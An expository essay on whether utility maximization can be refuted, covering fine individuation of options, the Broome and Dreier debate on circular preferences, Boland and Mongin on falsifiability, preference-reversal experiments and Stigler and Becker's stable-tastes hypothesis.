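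A utility function can fit any cycle of choices if the utility of picking an option can depend on the alternative. Suppose Maria picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. If we assign one unit of utility to each of these picks, given its alternative, and none to any other pick, all three choices maximize her utility. If she had made the opposite choices, we would have assigned the units to those instead. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that if an action counts as maximizing utility simply because the agent performs it, requirements of consistency no longer constrain what the agent does.

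The voting models were less empty than this because they could be tested. If a citizen gets the same satisfaction from voting at every election, she should be less likely to vote when the polling station is farther away. But if we let the satisfaction vary from one choice to the next and have no evidence for it except the choices, the models can fit any behavior.

Economists usually block this by assuming that utility depends only on the goods a person gets. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz points out that this excludes many possible motives. Someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may want to leave the banana for a friend, or may prefer whatever is on the left. The usual assumption allows her to prefer apples to bananas, but not to care about her friend's lunch. Since people care about such things, Schwarz thinks that economists' utility functions often misrepresent what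 people value. In a later post, Schwarz suggests letting utility depend on more than goods and restricting utility functions in some other way, but accepts that this may be less convenient for some purposes.

### Dividing the options

The most powerful method, which philosophers call fine individuation, is to say that what looks like one option is really several. This changes the list of options without specifying how the person ranks them.

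Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, give an example in which dividing one option into several is obviously sensible. A man offered beef stew or rice salad takes the stew on cold days and the salad on hot ones. An observer who doesn't know about the weather sees him reverse his choice for no apparent reason. If stew in cold weather and stew in hot weather count as different options, his choices fit an ordinary ranking.

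A person's history can matter in the same way. If Maria had soup yesterday, soup today may be less appealing, so we could count soup after soup and soup after salad as different options. In the dispute about AI, some writers go further and treat an agent's entire history as a single option.

Dividing by time is the easiest method, since it relies only on Hodgson's point that no two choices take place in identical circumstances. Piper makes a similar point about changing tastes and considers an experiment designed to get around it. A man is asked to press one of several buttons, each labeled with a complete ranking, and one of the rankings is circular. If he pressed that button, a charitable interpreter could still say that his tastes changed while he was reading the label.

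The excuse is less plausible in Sippel's experiment, where every order sheet was for the same hour in the laboratory. A defender would have to say that the students cared about when they wrote down each order.

To block fine individuation, an economist has to list in advance the differences that make something a different option. If the date is not on the list, Monday's apple and Wednesday's apple are the same option.

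### Menus that never overlap

If we divide options so finely that none of them ever appears on two menus, utility maximization rules out no behavior. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a violation of WARP requires an option that was available on more than one occasion. Longer cycles of revealed preference require this too, because each step has to share an option with the next.

The proof takes three steps:

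1. Give every option that the person chose a utility of 1, and every option that she rejected a utility of 0.
2. An option could get both numbers only if she chose it from one menu and rejected it from another. No option is on two menus, so this never happens.
3. On every menu, the option she chose has a utility of 1 and all the others have 0. Every choice therefore maximizes her utility.

Reny's utility function for purchases used the same numbers, but it often had to assign equal utility to a chosen bundle and a rejected one. The function here has no such ties, so ruling out indifference doesn't block the result.

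With three undated fruits, the proof fails at the second step. Maria chose the apple over the banana but rejected it for the cherry, so it would need a utility of both 1 and 0. The same is true of the other two fruits. If we mark each fruit with the date, there are six options instead of three:

| Day | Chosen (utility 1) | Rejected (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday's apple | Monday's banana |
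| Tuesday | Tuesday's banana | Tuesday's cherry |
| Wednesday | Wednesday's cherry | Wednesday's apple |

Dating the fruits removes the circle, but it also removes any prediction. If Maria has to choose between an apple and a banana on Thursday, both are new options, and we can't use what she did on Monday to predict which she will take. There are 720 ways to rank the six dated fruits without ties. Of these, 90 fit the choices in the table, and 90 fit each of the other seven patterns she could have produced.

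Baccelli and Mongin call this defect logical triviality. The consistency axiom survives, but only because it no longer has anything to compare.

A coarser division can leave much of the content in place. Suppose Maria chooses from all three pairs of fruit in winter and again in summer. Her six choices can form 64 patterns. If we also rule out ties, the number that utility maximization allows depends on how we divide the fruit:

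| What counts as the same option | Patterns allowed | Patterns excluded |
|---|---|---|
| An apple at any time | 6 | 58 |
| An apple in the same season | 36 | 28 |
| An apple on the same occasion | 64 | 0 |

If we count the same item as a different option in each season, a person can have one ranking in winter and another in summer, but a cycle in her choices within either season would still refute the hypothesis that she maximizes utility. The hypothesis stays testable only if options defined this way recur. Cold days recur, so we can check whether someone who chose stew on one cold day chooses it again on another.

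### Broome on where to stop

The philosopher John Broome worried about fine individuation because of its effect on theories of rationality. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he argued against a view named after David Hume. Moderate Humeans hold that no preference is irrational on its own, but that some combinations are, such as circular preferences. Extreme Humeans reject even that restriction.

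*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly.

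Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, yet he doesn't seem irrational. We can remove the circle by counting staying at home as a different option depending on whether the alternative is Rome or mountaineering. He then ranks staying at home instead of visiting Rome highest, followed by visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

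The problem is that the same method can make anyone's preferences transitive. "Where will it all end?" Broome asked in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Filipović invents an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If buying Fiat when Renault is the alternative counts as a different option from buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

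*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out Broome's two possible answers. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction between outcomes, but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Either way, if Herb has no good reason to care which shares are beside Fiat, the two versions of Fiat must have the same utility, and his preferences are circular again.

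Either answer requires a judgment that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves, which a Humean can't accept. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Broome's rule does give transitivity some content, but an economist can't apply it to a record of choices. If we replace the names of the options with letters, Maurice and Herb have made the same choices. The rule allows Maurice's choices but not Herb's because cowardice is a good reason and Herb's hatred isn't, and an economist can't learn this from the record.

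Even someone who knows the reasons may not be able to apply the rule. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit any. Broome's test is whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome. Filipović argues that we can't answer this without already knowing whether it is reasonable for Maurice to care about feeling silly. If it is, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred shouldn't count too.

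Broome's rule also separates options by the differences people should care about, but to test whether people maximize utility, economists need to know which differences they do care about. Suppose a superstitious shopper never buys bread on the 13th of the month. If superstition is a bad reason, the rule treats bread on the 13th as ordinary bread and counts her as inconsistent. But she may be maximizing a stable utility function, and an economist who noticed her habit could predict what she will do next month.

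### Dreier's impossible choices

The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend moderate Humeans without judging anyone's reasons. In *Rational preference* (1996), he wanted decision theory to serve as an account of practical rationality, so the theory had to rule something out.

After we divide Maurice's options according to their alternatives, transitivity still has one implication. He prefers staying at home (when the alternative is Rome) to visiting Rome, and he prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer staying at home (when the alternative is Rome) to mountaineering. But nobody can offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to staying at home is no longer Rome. So his behavior can't reveal an intransitive preference here, even if he has one.

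Dreier calls such preferences non-practical, and thinks that people can discover them by imagination. Maurice can ask himself whether he would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if there were nothing cowardly about it. His preferences are transitive if he would, and irrational if he wouldn't or if he had never noticed that they were circular.

Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but a trip to Italy makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She has no reason to prefer staying at home to mountaineering under any description, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable.

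Dreier could reply that in her case we should split Rome, not home, into separate options depending on the alternative. She would then have to prefer "Rome when the alternative is mountaineering" to "staying at home", which she probably does. But Mamou points out that people might then have to examine every such comparison before they could claim to be rational, and the test still wouldn't explain which options matter to them.

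Filipović thinks the test is too weak. Herb may well prefer Fiat beside Renault to Volkswagen, since he hates Fiat only when it is beside Volkswagen. He then passes the test, and so could anyone else whose choices form a circle, given a suitable set of imaginary preferences.

For an economist, the more basic problem is that Dreier's test relies on what people say rather than what they choose. Someone can fail the test, so transitivity isn't empty, but the failure would show up only in an interview. Samuelson began revealed preference theory partly to avoid relying on this kind of introspection.

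Mamou proposes that decision theory should start from a description that already includes everything that matters to the person, and leave the contents of that description to a separate theory. Filipović replies that Herb would include the neighboring shares, because they matter to him. Filipović would rather give up fine individuation and accept that rationality requires transitivity in some areas of life but not in others. On that view, transitivity might apply to Herb's investments and not to Maurice's holidays, but someone still has to decide which choices belong to which area.

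## Whether the maximization hypothesis can be refuted

Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether any observation could refute utility maximization, since one can make any choices fit the hypothesis by redescribing the options. Those who consider it irrefutable disagree about whether the cause is its logical form or the way economists defend it.

### Hutchison and Machlup

In 1938, the year of Samuelson's *Economica* article, the English economist Terence Hutchison published *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory*. He had been reading Wittgenstein, and according to the British Academy's memoir of him, his first paper was about tautologies. HET Website's *Terence W. Hutchison, 1912-2007* summarizes his charge that economics would remain a body of "empty tautologies" as long as it rested on deductions from hypothetical premises. He wanted economists to propose testable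 hypotheses.

Kizilkaya (2003) quotes a longer list of his complaints. He objected that economists did not specify which phenomena their generalizations covered, and that they made claims about tendencies, which have little content if other forces often counteract the tendency. For instance, if people merely tend to buy the best bundle they can afford, a shopper who violates GARP is hardly evidence against the claim.

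The Austrian-born economist Fritz Machlup answered Hutchison in 1955. Zanotti and Borella (2023) place his article in a debate between apriorists, who thought economists could know their axioms without testing them, and what Machlup called ultra-empiricists. Machlup counted Hutchison as an ultra-empiricist because Hutchison wanted independent tests of every assumption.

Machlup thought that fundamental assumptions, such as that people maximize, needed no independent test. An economist combines them with specific assumptions about the case, deduces a result and checks it. Suppose the economist predicts that a tax on apples will make Maria buy fewer, but Maria buys more. The economist first checks whether Maria's income rose or the shop absorbed the tax. On Machlup's view, the economist gives up the fundamental assumption only when someone offers a better theory, and then gives up the whole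 theory built on it.

The specific assumptions therefore matter a great deal. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, distinguishes auxiliary assumptions, which describe the environment of a test, from generative ones, from which the economist derives the hypothesis. If an auxiliary assumption is false, the test results are weaker evidence. So even an economist who doesn't test maximization itself has to check, for example, whether the price of apples rose.

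### Boland's argument from logical form

Machlup explained why economists might leave maximization alone. Lawrence Boland argued that they had no choice. Boland's 1981 article was called *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, and Boland (1992), in *The Principles of Economics*, restates its argument, which runs as follows:

1. One black swan refutes the statement "all swans are white", but no number of white swans verifies it, if the class of swans is unlimited.
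2. With "there is a black swan" it is the other way round. One black swan verifies it, but no number of white swans refutes it.
3. The maximization hypothesis, properly stated, is "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize." Nobody can verify this, because nobody can examine every decision-maker.
4. To refute it, a critic has to produce someone who maximizes nothing. A defender can then ask how the critic knows that there isn't something this person maximizes. The critic would have to rule out every candidate, which is as hopeless as ruling out a black swan.

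Boland concludes that the maximization hypothesis can be neither verified nor refuted. He does not consider it a tautology, since it could well be false. He calls it metaphysical, meaning that economists treat it as beyond question. He complains that many readers mistakenly thought he was defending its truth.

Boland himself points out a weakness in the argument. Utility maximization implies the Slutsky theorem, which divides a consumer's response to a price change into the effect of the new relative prices and the effect of being poorer or richer. In principle, one can state this theorem entirely in terms of prices and quantities. Boland accepts that logic alone does not rule out refuting maximization by refuting the theorem, and appeals instead to the practical difficulties of observation. But then the logical form of the hypothesis is no longer what makes it hard to refute.

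The economist Bruce Caldwell replied in 1983. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, he accepted that the hypothesis is irrefutable but said this was because it doesn't specify what people maximize. A claim that everyone maximizes "glitch" would have the same problem if nobody knew what glitch was.

Dasgupta and colleagues answer that we don't need to know what glitch is. If Maria maximizes glitch, her choices among soup, salad and pasta reflect a ranking of the three dishes by glitch. If she chooses soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup, she is not maximizing glitch or anything else that gives each dish a fixed and different amount. The hypothesis gets its content from the ranking, whatever the dishes are ranked by.

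Caldwell also argued that a violation of the revealed preference axioms would not conclusively refute the maximization hypothesis, because Maria's tastes or information might have changed between choices. This objection is harder to dismiss, and a version of it reappears below.

### Mongin's refutation

Boland took his account of "all-and-some" statements from the philosopher John Watkins, who had discussed examples like "For every metal there is a melting point". Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, shows that Watkins's rule fails for the maximization hypothesis, to which Boland had applied it.

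Mongin states the hypothesis as "For every consumer there exists a continuous function V that represents his preferences." This has the form Boland described. But a standard theorem shows that it is equivalent to four axioms, which say that preferences are complete, reflexive (every bundle is at least as good as itself), transitive and continuous. Transitivity is a universal statement, so a single counterexample refutes it. Logically equivalent statements have the same counterexamples, so a violation of transitivity also refutes the original hypothesis.

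One can also see this without the axioms. Suppose a consumer strictly prefers a to b, finds b at least as good as c, and finds c at least as good as a. Any function that represented these preferences would have to satisfy

V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a),

which would make V(a) greater than itself. Three observations therefore eliminate every possible utility function at once. Boland was right that a critic can't examine the candidates one by one, but the critic doesn't need to.

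Dasgupta and colleagues make the same logical point with a hypothesis about baldness. Suppose someone claims that every person raised outside a clinic breathed in, during their first year, some air pollutant that makes everyone exposed to it in infancy completely bald by 25. A single 30-year-old with hair who was raised outside a clinic refutes the claim. Nobody has to test any pollutants, even though there may be endlessly many to consider.

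Mongin borrows a simpler example from Herbert Simon to explain where Watkins's rule goes wrong. Suppose the hypothesis is that there is a number k such that y = kx in every observation. If x is 1, 2 and 3 while y is 2, 4 and 7, no k fits all three observations, so the hypothesis is false even though it only asserts that some k exists. Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives the hypothesis that for every observation there is a k such that y = kx. The values 2, 2 and 7/3 satisfy it for the same data, and suitable values exist for any data in which x is never zero.

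This difference explains much of the dispute over vacuity. The hypothesis that all of Maria's choices maximize one ranking is like Simon's first statement, and a circle in her choices refutes it. The claim that each choice maximizes some ranking, possibly a different one each time, is like the reversed statement and cannot be refuted. Fine individuation, taken far enough, replaces the first claim with the second.

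In *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, Boylan and O'Gorman (1987) reject both Boland's treatment of the hypothesis and Mongin's argument that it is falsifiable in this form. They are also unpersuaded by Boland's defense of a metaphysical core.

### Boland's answer

In a 1992 note, Boland conceded part of the point. He wrote that the problem was that the hypothesis is incomplete, and, citing Mongin, that it may be refutable once completed, for example by adding that the function being maximized is transitive. He did not withdraw his conclusion, but his argument was now mainly about how economists use the hypothesis.

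Boland argues that researchers in every program rank their assumptions by how readily they will question them, and that the assumptions they are least willing to question are the program's metaphysics. Neoclassical economists set out to explain any given phenomenon as a result of maximizing behavior, so they treat a failure as a reason to try another model. For Boland, the only substantive question is whether a theorist will say in advance what would persuade them that the approach had failed.

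This claim differs from the one in his 1981 title. It is about economists' habits, so it could be true of some economists and false of others, and evidence about what they do when tests fail is relevant to it. The argument from logical form works only if "something" is left completely unspecified. Even then, Mongin doubts that one can drop transitivity and still speak of maximizing, because a circle of preferences has no most preferred option.

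### Describing the options

Dasgupta and colleagues agree with Mongin about the logic but side with Boland on the conclusion. They divide an attempted refutation into four stages. An economist picks a person, identifies the menus that this person faces, observes some choices, and shows that no ranking rationalizes them. Boland places the obstacle in the last stage, but a violation of WARP is enough to show that no ranking rationalizes the choices. For Dasgupta and colleagues, the obstacle is identifying the menus.

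In their example of the man who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones, an observer who ignores the weather sees him reverse his choice from a single menu. When an economist finds such a violation, there are three possibilities:

- The economist described the options as the man sees them, and he is not maximizing.
- The economist described them wrongly, and under the right description his choices are consistent.
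- The economist described them wrongly, and his choices are inconsistent under the right description too.

When a person's choices seem inconsistent, the choices alone don't reveal whether he failed to maximize utility or the economist misdescribed his options. If there were only a few possible descriptions, the economist could refute the hypothesis by finding a violation under each. But a meal, for example, has endlessly many features that might matter to the person eating it, so the economist can't check every description. For the same reason, passing a test doesn't verify the hypothesis, since choices that are consistent under the economist's description may be inconsistent under the right one.

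Games provide a less contrived case of a wrong description. In this game from Dasgupta and colleagues, Maria chooses a row and Tom chooses a column. Each cell shows her payoff, then his.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Center | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

Maria has no reason to play Bottom, because Center never gives her a lower payoff and sometimes gives her a higher one. If Tom expects her to avoid Bottom, he can gain only from Right. He plays Right, and she plays Top for a payoff of 2. If Center is unavailable, Tom can gain only from Middle, so he plays Middle, and Maria plays Bottom for a payoff of 1 instead of Top for 0.

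She chose Top when Bottom was available and then Bottom when Top was available, which violates WARP. Yet both times she got the best outcome she could. Removing Center changed what Tom would do, and therefore her payoff from playing Top. Her choices are inconsistent if an economist treats the rows as her options, but not if the economist treats the payoffs as her options.

Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish their argument from Caldwell's. Caldwell thought an economist could establish a violation of WARP but could not then attribute it to a failure to maximize. They argue that an economist cannot establish even the violation without assuming a description of the options.

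### Is this only the general problem of testing?

Every scientific test relies on more than the hypothesis being tested, a point philosophers call the Duhem–Quine thesis. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is an example of it. Astronomers met the same problem when Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Ostapiuk (2024) recounts in *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics* that they kept the theory and supposed that an unknown outer planet was pulling Uranus off course. The philosopher Karl Popper generally distrusted such rescues, but he approved of this one because astronomers could test it.

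By that standard, distinguishing options by the weather is a better rescue than distinguishing them by date, because dates never recur but cold days do, and the man may contradict the hypothesis by choosing salad on the next one. Once we fix a description that lets options recur, maximization is as refutable as Newton's theory combined with a particular list of planets.

Astronomers can find a planet with a telescope without assuming that Newton was right. Economists have no such independent check if choices are the only evidence allowed. They must learn which differences between options matter to a person from the same choices they use to test whether that person maximizes utility. Asking the person would help, but revealed preference theory began as an attempt to do without such questions.

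The argument of Dasgupta and colleagues is a severe form of the general problem. It establishes that nobody can refute the claim that people maximize under some description, but it establishes little about the claim economists test, which specifies a description. Dasgupta and colleagues require that the observer control and know every conceivable feature of the environment before a refutation counts as conclusive. That requirement would rule out conclusive refutations in chemistry as well.

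### What a utility function adds

Even a refutable hypothesis can include claims that no observation bears on. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, separate these claims from the rest by weakening a theory as much as possible without changing which finite sets of data would refute it. The published version (2014) defines a theory's empirical content as this weakened version, the "least restrictive observationally equivalent theory".

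Suppose Maria always prefers the bundle with more bread and compares apples only when the bread is equal. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it, for much the same reason as in Richter's example of a consumer who cares first about the total quantity. She therefore maximizes a ranking but not a utility function.

No record of a consumer's choices could show whether the ranking she maximizes can be represented by a utility function. Any record includes only finitely many bundles, and we can number those from worst to best, which gives a utility function that fits all her observed choices. So saying that a utility function exists adds nothing testable to saying that she maximizes a ranking. When Chambers and colleagues reduce utility maximization to its empirical content, they keep the ranking and drop the function.

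They also find that the testable part of any theory is a list of combinations of observations that must never occur together, such as "x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as z, and x is not at least as good as z". Contrary to Popper's view, a statement can be universal without being refutable. For example, nobody could refute "all swans are white" if there were no way to record that a swan was not white.

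Maximization also has no content if an economist can observe only that one option is at least as good as another, and never that it is not, because indifference among all options fits every record. This qualifies Mongin's refutation, because his circle needs one strict preference, and seeing Maria take the soup doesn't by itself show that she liked it more than the salad. When a shopper rejects a cheaper bundle, local non-satiation implies that she strictly preferred the one she bought.

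That assumption also shows how two claims that have no empirical content separately can have some together. Maximization alone excludes no purchases, and neither does local non-satiation, since a person can want more bread and still shop at random. Together, they imply GARP. Chambers and colleagues prove that two theories can jointly rule out more than they do separately only if at least one of them makes claims that no data could refute. This partly supports Machlup, because an assumption that fails Hutchison's standard on its own may still make a prediction possible.

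Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) ask in *General revealed preference theory* when a hypothesis about something unobservable has a practical test. They point out that trying a finite number of utility functions and finding that none fits the data does not refute maximization, because there are always more to try. SARP avoids this search because it is stated only in terms of observed choices, and a computer can find a violation in a finite number of steps.

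Their theorem covers a wide class of theories. If observing a theory's hidden part, in this case Maria's ranking, would let us express the theory entirely as universal statements that an algorithm can list, then the theory has an equivalent set of such statements about observable things alone. Preference maximization qualifies because completeness and transitivity are universal statements about a ranking.

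Other theories cannot be refuted by any finite set of observations. Chambers and colleagues imagine a universe with infinitely many men and women, and a theory that each man can be matched to exactly one woman, where nobody can observe who is matched to whom. The theory is false if the two infinite populations differ in size, but finite data could not reveal this. Boland's argument would be sound for this theory. Even if the matches were visible, the theory would still require only that each man have a partner somewhere.

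### Maximization as a hard core

Economists can still refuse to accept a refutation, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists routinely do. In his account, a research program has a hard core of commitments that its members agree not to question, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He did not consider this unscientific. He called a program progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they merely explain away each failure afterward.

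Spiro Latsis applied this scheme to the economic theory of the firm in 1972. He put profit maximization in the hard core and argued that the program was degenerating. In his view, the theory treated managers as if in a building with a single exit, where the situation dictates what anyone would do, so there is no need to study how people decide. He thought Herbert Simon's work on decision-making in firms was a promising rival.

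Mark Blaug, who also drew on Lakatos, was more concerned with how economists behaved. Ostapiuk cites his complaint that they praised falsification without practicing it. Hausman, in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics*, describes similar behavior more sympathetically. He argues that economists' confidence comes mainly from the axioms, so when a prediction fails, they have to replace the model but can usually keep the axioms behind it.

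Ostapiuk identifies two ways economists have protected maximization from psychologists' findings. They leave utility undefined, so whatever people choose can count as maximizing it. They also define rationality as doing one's best within limits of time, information and mental ability, so an apparent mistake becomes a sensible response to a limit. For example, if Maria overlooks a cheaper loaf, an economist can say that looking for it may not have been worth the trouble.

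Some of these protections have more empirical content than others. If effort explains Maria's mistake, she should look harder when the saving is €5 than when it is five cents, and an experimenter can test this by varying the stakes. Some economists also rule out the easiest adjustment, as George Stigler and Gary Becker did by refusing to explain behavior through changes in tastes. Whether maximization is a hard core in Lakatos's sense, and whether its protection has been progressive, thus depends on what economists did in particular cases.

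### Preference reversals

The best-known case began with the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who reported in 1971 that people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to show that the finding did not apply to economics. One of their pairs of gambles was the following:

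| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier gamble | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Suppose Maria chooses the safer of two gambles, but would sell it for $4 and would not sell the riskier one for less than $7. If she considers each gamble as good as its price, her preferences form a circle. She prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, which is as good to her as $7. She prefers $7 to $4, and $4 is as good to her as the safer gamble.

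Grether and Plott listed 13 possible explanations of the earlier results, most of which would have left economic theory unharmed. Subjects might have been confused, for instance, or might not have bothered to think because they had little to gain. The two economists designed their experiments to exclude as many of these explanations as they could, and paid some subjects according to their decisions, but the reversals remained. With real payments, subjects who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one about 70 percent of the time. The opposite reversal was much rarer, which makes random error an unlikely explanation.

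They wrote that the result, taken at face value, suggested that no principle of optimization lay behind even the simplest human choices. But they thought economists should not discard preference theory because of such exceptions, since no available alternative covered as wide a range of behavior. Machlup had described almost exactly this policy 24 years earlier.

Other economists first repeated the experiment with larger stakes and more practice, which reduced the reversals in some cases but did not eliminate them. In the later 1980s, Charles Holt and, separately, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra argued that the experimental procedure might produce the reversals. To give subjects a reason to name honest prices, experimenters drew an offer at random and bought the gamble if the offer was at least the stated price. That procedure is itself a gamble, and it guarantees honest prices only if people satisfy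 the independence axiom of expected utility. Someone with a transitive ranking who violates independence might therefore name prices that look like a reversal.

This rescue gave up one part of the standard theory to keep another, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden did the reverse. In their regret theory, how much a person values an outcome depends on what the rejected gamble would have paid, so her preferences can run in a circle even though she maximizes something in each choice. This is close to Boland's formula that there is always something people maximize, but regret theory predicts which circles should occur, so it can be refuted.

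In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested these explanations against each other. They asked subjects to choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of money lying between the two stated prices, and arranged the payments so that the result did not rely on independence. In Maria's case the sum might be $5. If she prefers the riskier gamble to $5, and $5 to the safer gamble, her choices form a circle. If she prefers $5 to the riskier gamble, she overpriced that gamble at $7. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circles of choices, while in about two thirds the subject had overpriced the riskier gamble.

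This finding was partly favorable to the hypothesis that a single transitive ranking governs choices, because most of the inconsistency came from the pricing. But no single ranking explains both the choices and the prices of a person who ranks two gambles one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. An economist could restore a single ranking by treating "the gamble when I am choosing" and "the gamble when I am pricing" as different options. These options recur, unlike fruit distinguished by date, so the hypothesis can still be tested, but this approach abandons the idea that preferences exist independently of how one asks about them.

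Economists thus questioned maximization without giving it up. They stopped protecting independence from contrary evidence, and at least some were willing to give up transitivity, as regret theory showed. They also tested the defenses based on confusion and low stakes and reported that those defenses failed, which they would not have done if they had put the hypothesis beyond question. Yet most applied economists went on assuming stable rankings in models of taxes, wages and trade, as Grether and Plott had said they should until a better theory was available.

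## Stable and identical preferences as a source of predictions

Applied economists assume that people's rankings are stable, which simplifies their models and also allows utility maximization to rule out some sequences of purchases. If tastes could change between observations, any sequence of purchases would be consistent with utility maximization, even for people who always want more.

Maria's second dataset shows why. She bought 4 loaves and 2 apples when a loaf cost €2 and an apple €1, and 2 loaves and 4 apples when the prices were swapped, which violates GARP. Now suppose that her utility from a loaves and b apples was a^0.8 × b^0.2 on the first trip. Someone with this utility function always spends 80 percent of her money on loaves, so Maria's €10 bought 4 loaves and 2 apples. If the exponents were swapped before the second trip, she spent 80 percent on apples and bought 2 loaves and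 4 apples. Both purchases maximized her utility at the time. We can explain any list of purchases this way by setting each trip's exponents equal to the shares of her money that she spent on each good. Local non-satiation doesn't rule this out, since she always wants more of something.

Economists avoid this result by requiring one utility function to fit every purchase, as Crawford and De Rock do. Every GARP test therefore assumes stable tastes. Changing tastes are a much more plausible explanation for violations in two years of supermarket records than for violations in Sippel's laboratory.

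### Giving up taste as an explanation

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to do without this freedom. Their title is a Latin proverb about not arguing over tastes, which people usually take as advice to end a discussion once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as saying that people don't argue over tastes for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Tastes, they suggested, "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people".

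If Tom goes to concerts and his neighbor Maria doesn't, an economist who assumes that preferences are stable and identical can't explain this by saying that Tom likes music more. The economist has to find a difference in their incomes or in the prices they face.

Stigler and Becker wanted readers to judge the assumption that tastes are stable and identical by how useful its explanations were. They did not claim to have proved it, and they listed facts that they could not explain, including inflation and the rarity of polygyny in modern societies. They called their hypothesis trivial, because economists who adopt it are only applying their usual logic as widely as possible. They also thought it demanding, because those economists may not hand difficult cases over to psychologists. The hypothesis is thus closer to a rule of research, like the commitments in Lakatos's hard core, than to a finding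 about people.

### Music and heroin

An obvious difficulty is that people acquire tastes. The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. To explain this with constant tastes, Stigler and Becker used a theory in which households don't want market goods for their own sake. They want what the theory calls commodities, such as meals or the appreciation of music, and they produce these themselves:

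U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(market goods, time, skill, other inputs).

The shadow price of a commodity Z, which nobody sells, is what it costs the household to produce one more unit, including the value of the household's time. Two people who pay the same prices in shops can face different shadow prices because their wages or skills differ.

Suppose Maria could earn €20 an hour and, as a novice, needs an hour of listening to get one unit of music appreciation, so its shadow price is €20. After a year of concerts she has learned what to listen for and needs only half an hour, so the price has fallen to €10. She consumes more music appreciation for the same reason that she would buy more apples if their price halved, and her utility function U has not changed.

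She doesn't necessarily spend more time on music. Say she started with 4 units a week, which took 4 hours. If she now consumes 6 units, she needs only 3 hours, but if she consumes 12, she needs 6. Her hours grow only if her demand is elastic, which here means that her consumption more than doubles when the price halves.

An hour of listening today also makes later hours more productive, and this return lowers the real cost of listening now. Older people have fewer years left to benefit from it, so Stigler and Becker expected the growing attachment to music to be stronger in the young. We could not predict this age difference from the claim that Maria's taste for music grew.

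For heroin they reversed the argument. Past use reduces the euphoria a dose provides, so the shadow price of euphoria rises. Suppose a user once needed one dose for each unit of euphoria and now needs two. If he cuts back only from 4 units of euphoria to 3, his use rises from 4 doses to 6. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes have not changed.

### Advertising

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the central function of advertising is to create desires. Stigler and Becker replied that it could work by changing how much of a commodity people think they get from a product. If someone buys x units of a product and A is the amount of advertising, then

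Z = g(A) × x, and the shadow price of Z is p ÷ g(A),

where p is the product's price in the shop and g(A) is the amount of the commodity that the buyer believes each unit provides. The belief may be false.

One of their examples is jewelry that people buy for social prestige. Suppose a bracelet costs €100 and buyers think it provides one unit of prestige. An advertising campaign persuades them that it provides 1.5 units, so the jeweler can now charge €150. Customers want prestige as much as before and a unit of it still costs €100, so they have no reason to switch to furs or large cars.

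This account has different implications for firms, so it is more than a change of vocabulary. In the textbook account, a firm under perfect competition gains nothing from advertising, since consumers know that its product is the same as everyone else's. In Stigler and Becker's account, the jeweler may be the only maker of this bracelet and still be one of many sellers of prestige, with good reason to advertise. They concluded that more competition in prestige can even strengthen this incentive, because a dominant seller lowers the price of prestige by supplying more of it, while a small seller does not.

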